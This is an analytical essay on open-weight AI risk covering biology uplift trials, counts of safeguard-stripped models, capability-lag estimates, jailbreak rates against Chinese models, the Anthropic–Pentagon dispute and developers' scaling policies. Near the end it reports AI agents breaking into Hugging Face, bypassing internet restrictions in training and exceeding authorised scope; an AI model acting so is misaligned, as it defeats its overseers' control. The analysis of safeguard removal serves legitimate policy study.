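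These similar scores partly support OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because withholding it would have kept little from anyone who could download the Chinese models. But OpenAI chose the limit and ran the test itself, and it wanted to release the model. Unlike the other nine developers, it published its results, so others could criticise them.

### Does a willing model make people more dangerous?

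A modified model may give detailed instructions that its user cannot carry out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. No participant received technical instruction, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

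Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been almost equal.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

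Some of the other results favoured AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

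Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 9%, with an interval from 5% to 16%. This analysis makes better use of the data, but the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison.

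The trial's results suggest some reasons why good test scores did not lead to better laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers about one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did not do better, and the AI group became less confident in the AI's help during the study.

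AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems. Experts also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The two studies are compatible because someone can find the right answer on a screen and still fail to keep cells alive. For the same reason, a modified model's high score on the knowledge test that Dombrowski and colleagues used does not show that the model would help its user build a weapon.

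### What changes with newer models

Participants in the laboratory trial used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August 2025. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This made the trial more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can switch such filters off. But the trial did not test a modified open-weight model, because switching off a filter does not remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

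Those models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised systems that make far fewer errors in biological analysis, including the kind of error that hindered participants in the trial. People may also have become better at using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

The trial may be a better guide to open-weight models, which trail the leading models. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent tests, so by the summer of 2026 people could probably download models about as capable as those in the trial. If ability in biology followed the same pattern, those models would give a novice modest help at most. That conclusion will become outdated as open-weight models improve, and nobody can withdraw the stronger ones after release if a later trial finds a large effect.

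The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a novice would have to find or build, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help. People with scientific training might also get more out of the same models, because they can recognise a wrong answer.

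Some other harms require no physical skill. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The images are themselves the harm, so once someone has removed the safeguards, no obstacle comparable to laboratory work remains. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. An attacker still needs a target with a weakness, but a model can do much of the work, as Anthropic's records of misuse show.

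## Repository counts and capability comparisons: open-weight and foreign models

Researchers have counted modified models on public websites to learn how often people remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

10a Labs searched a large model-sharing site with 55 search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. This produced 17,727 repositories (online folders that hold a model's files). OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The rest were blends of several models and sets of harmful training data.

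### Why deleting a model does little

Compression shrinks a model so that it can run on an ordinary computer. Most people who make compressed copies do not remove the safeguards themselves. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 publishers of models with the safeguards removed and at least 1,011 publishers of compressed copies of those models. Only 24% of the first group also made compressed copies.

The originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, often in other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites. These copies stay up if a site deletes the original.

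Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a site that wanted to reduce the supply would probably achieve more by acting against them than against any three of the thousand or so publishers of originals. Removing their copies would not remove half of the models, though, because a model can also have copies from other accounts, and somebody else could still copy the original. If the three accounts had made a random 52% of the copies, a model with two copies would lose both only about 27% of the time. One of the three also converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is models without safeguards, so closing it would mostly remove legitimate work.

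One of these accounts, which had made 936 copies (11% of the total), disappeared from the site along with its models after 10a Labs had collected the data. 10a Labs says that further copies persist elsewhere but gives no figure, so we do not know how much harder the models became to find.

For most of the study period, people published about 89 original modified models a month. After a new tool automated much of the work in November 2025, the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of new applications that use such models had started to rise earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links this rise to easier installation. If that is right, limiting how easily people can find and install modified models would matter more than limiting who makes them, but the only evidence is that the two changes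 happened at about the same time.

### What the counts do not show

10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on a site where programmers share code. An AI classifier labelled 411 of them, or 25%, explicitly malicious. This broad label covers programs for hacking and fraud as well as content that exploits the absence of safeguards. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The classifier labelled the other 75% ambiguous, because a program that tests a network's security, for example, can help either a defender or an attacker.

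Nobody checked the labels by hand. Suppose that only 15% of the applications were malicious, and that the classifier caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 13.5% of the harmless ones. It would then have labelled about 410 applications as malicious, almost exactly the number 10a Labs reports, and nearly half of those labels would be wrong. The classifier could also have missed malicious applications, in which case the true share would be higher.

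Even a correct label only describes what a program is for, and doesn't prove that anyone has used it to cause harm. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (public bookmarks from other users) in total. They averaged seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

Repository counts also don't measure the number of users. One person may publish or download dozens of models, and a business may download one and serve thousands of customers with it. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that a full picture is hard to get because people run these models on their own computers. It also notes that people can get modified models from ordinary public websites, although one of the US lawmakers who watched a demonstration of such models in April said they were available on "kind of the black market".

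Download counts reflect use slightly better than repository counts do. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of modified models and found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 providers for nearly 86%. Demand therefore seems to be concentrated as well as supply, which strengthens the case for a point of control. But Sokhansanj found that uncompressed models remained the most downloaded, so compressed copies may matter less than 10a Labs suggests. Download counts can also overstate use, because an automated system can fetch the same model many times.

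Sokhansanj also put unsafe requests to 20 modified models. In an early version of the study, which 10a Labs cites, the models complied with 74.1% of the requests, so calling a model "uncensored" is often an exaggeration.

10a Labs' total is 44% higher than Sokhansanj's, but the two studies searched in different ways, so the difference is not evidence of growth. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a third method, which starts from a small set of known examples and predicts which related models also lack safeguards. It identified about 11,000 models. All three studies put the supply in the thousands. Lin and colleagues describe finding the models as the biggest barrier to studying them.

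Many of these models are also small. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs counted hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is at least 350 times as many as any of these smaller models has. A count that gives both the same weight is therefore a poor measure of the most dangerous capabilities.

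### Measuring the capability lag

For those capabilities, the date someone first publishes a strong enough model matters more than the number of copies. The capability lag is a way to estimate that date.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of the year had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its capabilities index and repeated the same comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

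1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Look back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these daily gaps. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI tested what counts as "significantly" by recalculating the index many times with randomly resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, a threshold that favors the open-weight model. If the model must instead have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

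Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how the stricter count works. It scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It was therefore at least five months behind on the day it came out, and the gap would keep growing daily until a better open-weight model appeared.

The UK's AISI used a simpler method for cyber skills. It gave each model up to five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, looked for a closed model with a similar success rate, and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so the lag was four months. In longer tests, where a model had to attack a whole simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the upper figure of seven months. AISI considers the longer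 tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Other estimates vary more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on cyber skills.

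| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 (via Signal and Syntax) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | About 4 months |
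| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates disagree partly because the tests differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, whereas CAISI's eight-month estimate also covers mathematics, science and software.

Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Second, developers of closed models do not release all their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows. On the first point, *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some companies that host open-weight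 models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

### When did open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview?

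If we add Epoch AI's four-month lag to the April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model should have appeared in August. The stricter count gives October, and AISI's range for cyber skills gives August to November. AISI warned against using its result this way because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and earlier lags might not predict how soon others would match it.

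We can check the forecast with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and awards points for each stage of a working attack. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, so no match for Mythos Preview had appeared by June.

Kimi K3 came next, in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 32%. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

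GLM-5.3 did much better. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, as Kumari reports. Chance could easily explain that difference. On 17 September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. An open-weight model had therefore matched Mythos Preview on this test within about five months, which is in the range implied by AISI's lag figure.

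Broader measures are less clear. Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3, announced in August, six to seven months behind the closed models. That corresponds to January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. CAISI's estimate of about four months corresponds to April, the month of the Mythos announcement. By December 2026, an open-weight model had caught up on at least one demanding test, but perhaps not across all cyber work.

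Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so this ability makes it more urgent for defenders to distribute repairs quickly, even when they find the flaw first.

People with only a home computer may have to wait longer for such a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year. If that pattern holds for cyber skills, a model that runs on a home computer would match Mythos Preview by April 2027.

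### China's rules and their priorities

Most of the open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, and their developers have their own rules to follow. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

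The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. A 2024 technical document on what an assessment should cover lists 31 risks, starting with violations of those values. The provider must show that its model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

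These rules are binding and can delay a release, as the assessment did with Baidu's ERNIE-Bot. But they mainly govern the output of services offered to people in China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they set no separate test for publishing weights that foreigners can download. A developer could therefore satisfy the Chinese authorities and still release a model that helps people abroad attack computers.

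An American developer's limit on cyber skills and a Chinese limit on political speech have different aims, so obeying one does little to achieve the other's aim. The Chinese rules are easy to evade once the weights are public. Someone who removes a Chinese model's refusals may remove the political ones along with those about weapons.

Some Chinese developers do more for safety than the rules require. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and publicly justified the delay on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing so. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that China's handling of such risks was becoming more sophisticated. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests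 and monitor its work, but the weights that people download include only the training, not those systems.

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used publicly known ways to get past its safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. It also resisted all 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent (tricking it into working for someone other than its user), though attacks that CAISI tailored to each model were more successful.

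Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber tasks in the joint British and American assessment. The two institutes published the finding on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and Moonshot went ahead with the release. The institutes could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones.

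Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari adds that Anthropic's researchers could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

Weak safeguards are a problem in Western models as well as Chinese ones. In 10a Labs' count, 57% of the modified models came from Western developers, mostly Meta, and 38% from Chinese ones, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and then stayed near half. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen because it is popular, rather than because it is Chinese. The similar laboratory results for Qwen and Meta's Llama support this view.

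### Can a rival government judge fairly?

These evaluations warrant caution because CAISI and Anthropic both have an interest in presenting Chinese models as unsafe. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Several of CAISI's tests are also private, so Z.ai cannot check them.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards also tested the models under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public receives them, with the companies' filters on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on safeguards. The comparison is fair for judging what a person who downloads the model can do, but it is a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai runs its service.

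Other details count in CAISI's favour. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly, and it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. It also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time of its release.

CAISI's estimates of the lag also don't all lean the same way. It put GLM-5.2 further behind the frontier than Epoch AI's average for general ability, but put GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than Epoch AI did. An agency that only wanted to belittle Chinese models would not have published the second estimate, although one that wanted to warn about them might have. The British institute reached much the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's cyber skills. This is useful support, but a test by a neutral country would be stronger evidence, because Britain is an American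 ally and the two institutes work together.

Outsiders can repeat some of this work because anyone can download the model. But a Chinese institute would need Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release claim this kind of outside scrutiny as one of its main benefits. Bengio and colleagues list research, access, transparency and reproducibility among the advantages, and add that closed developers often adopt safety methods that others first developed on open-weight models. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work.

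Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small security team testing its own network repeatedly could afford more attempts with the open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far in the attack.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders more than attackers. After GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). He thinks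 companies should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

Both arguments depend on how quickly defenders act. A software company with good engineers can use GLM-5.3 to find and repair its own flaws. A hospital with old equipment can get the same model, but may have nobody to run it and no way to install repairs. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Open release therefore probably helps well-resourced defenders most and leaves slower ones more exposed.

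Governments have done little to control these releases. The White House has a voluntary scheme for checking certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. Companies that host very large models for others may be easier to supervise, because few people own the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. Moonshot's licence already requires some of these companies to sign a separate agreement, and a similar clause could in principle include safety conditions. But the requirement does not apply to organisations that run the model only for themselves, and a well-funded attacker could also run it this way.

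## Case studies: developers' own limits under pressure from customers and rivals

A developer that writes safety conditions into a licence or contract has to insist on them when a large customer objects or when a competitor offers the same service without them. Several disputes in 2026 show how developers behave under that pressure.

A case study can show who asked for what, how the other side replied and what changed as a result, but not how often the same thing happens. The known cases are not a fair sample, because a developer that refuses a customer in public ends up in the news and sometimes in court, while one that gives way quietly usually does not.

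### A customer that wanted every lawful use

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI directs weapons to kill without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

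In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two. What followed is unusually well documented because Anthropic later sued. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts, drawing on months of emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's negotiator, Emil Michael.

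Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. It defended its limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could be so serious. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

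The department's main objection was about authority. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. He also feared the company could disable or alter Claude during a battle. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

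That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but the government went much further. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and made two threats that are hard to reconcile. He said he might declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

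Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and some other agencies six months to replace them. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

### What the replacement supplier agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says it opposed the supply chain designation and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. But OpenAI accepted the general permission that Anthropic had refused.

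| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, apart from the two below | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

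OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker as written than Anthropic's, because it applies only where existing rules already require human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. It also supplies the model only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. If OpenAI is right on both points, its limit may be harder to break than Anthropic's, which relied entirely on the customer keeping its promise.

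Surveillance was the harder issue. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites press reports that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down mainly over data the government can buy, such as phone location and web browsing records. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data. OpenAI's original contract banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. Transformer considered this ban close to worthless, since it would allow monitoring under almost any constraint, and the Defense Intelligence Agency already holds that it can buy location data without a warrant.

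On 2 March, after several days of public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. The department thus accepted from OpenAI a narrower version of what it had refused Anthropic a few days earlier. What counts as deliberate is still open to dispute, and the ban does not cover every use of purchased data.

OpenAI says it keeps full control over the filters, but it has also agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks which clause would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. The published parts of the contract do not settle this.

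OpenAI's control over its filters also weakens one of the department's reasons, the fear that a supplier could interfere during a battle. Anthropic could not reach a model after delivering it, whereas OpenAI can update the filters on a system the military is using. If the department had mainly feared interference, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. It seems to have cared more about whether the supplier accepted the principle that the government decides.

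In May the department announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The Miami Herald reported that they too accepted "any lawful use". In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving its classified work off Anthropic but was about to finish.

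Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the department delay and extra work but did not deprive it of capable AI. The refusal may not have prevented any surveillance or autonomous killing, since the dispute is not evidence that the department planned either. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it.

### Two courts disagree

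Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that the law in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would commit any. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Judge Lin's order does not oblige the government to use Claude, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

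On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from any person, does not require a hostile motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to two episodes. In one, Claude turned down questions from scientists at a government agency, and in the other, Anthropic raised objections to a military operation that might have gone ahead.

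Judge Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently. The refusals she considered came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in what appears to be the same operation, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

The majority's best point, explained in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude's training could constrain an operation even if Anthropic had no access to it, because the model could refuse an order on the battlefield without anyone at the company acting. This is more plausible than Michael's fear of a backdoor. But it applies to any model trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

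The majority also decided that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned on AI safety. If that view stands, the department could exclude a supplier for insisting on a safeguard, provided it reasonably considered the safeguard a risk to its operations.

In early December 2026 both rulings were still in force. Judge Lin's order blocks the wider ban, but the department can still keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts and those of its subcontractors. A contractor has to remove Claude only if the department tells it to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on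 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute could discourage other developers from setting limits. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

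However, OpenAI restated all three of its red lines in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also said that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest uses. A law would protect a developer from losing a contract to a less careful rival because it would bind both.

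In February the government had objected to limits on its own conduct, but in June it wanted stronger limits on what others could do with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It restricted both models that month, and its stated concern was that their safeguards could fail, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic.

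### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though this hurt the company considerably, but in the same month it weakened a promise about how it develops its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company must have before it builds or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. By 2024 the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, but the company would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

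Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum came the same day, but the change concerned competitors, and the court's account does not connect the two.

The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. A developer with a six-month lead can delay the most advanced capabilities by about three months if it pauses for that long. If a rival is equally advanced, the same pause barely delays those capabilities, but the developer still loses customers and influence.

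Critics can reply that the new promise stops applying when a developer has close rivals, which is when it is under the most pressure to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can be in the lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. And the original promise might have encouraged other developers to make similar ones, which the race model suggests can happen when rivals also fear a disaster.

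OpenAI has a comparable clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its most capable models need. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

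The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it means the least careful developer influences how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 40%. If OpenAI decided that the rival's release had made most of its own protection pointless, it could in principle weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41% of attempts and still satisfy the last condition.

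The duty to announce a change is therefore the most useful part of the clause, because it lets outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasons. They would find it harder to notice if the company kept its formal requirements but tested its models less thoroughly.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

Competitors sometimes copy a developer's restraint. OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic in restricting access to their most cyber-capable models. Google did so after Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3, so the prospect of a strong open-weight alternative did not immediately end the practice. Restricting access may be fairly easy to copy because a company can still sell the model to vetted customers while avoiding some of the blame for attacks.

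OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

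OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work even when no law requires it. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, which could also have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. A company has less reason to pause when its model works well and the danger falls mainly on other people.

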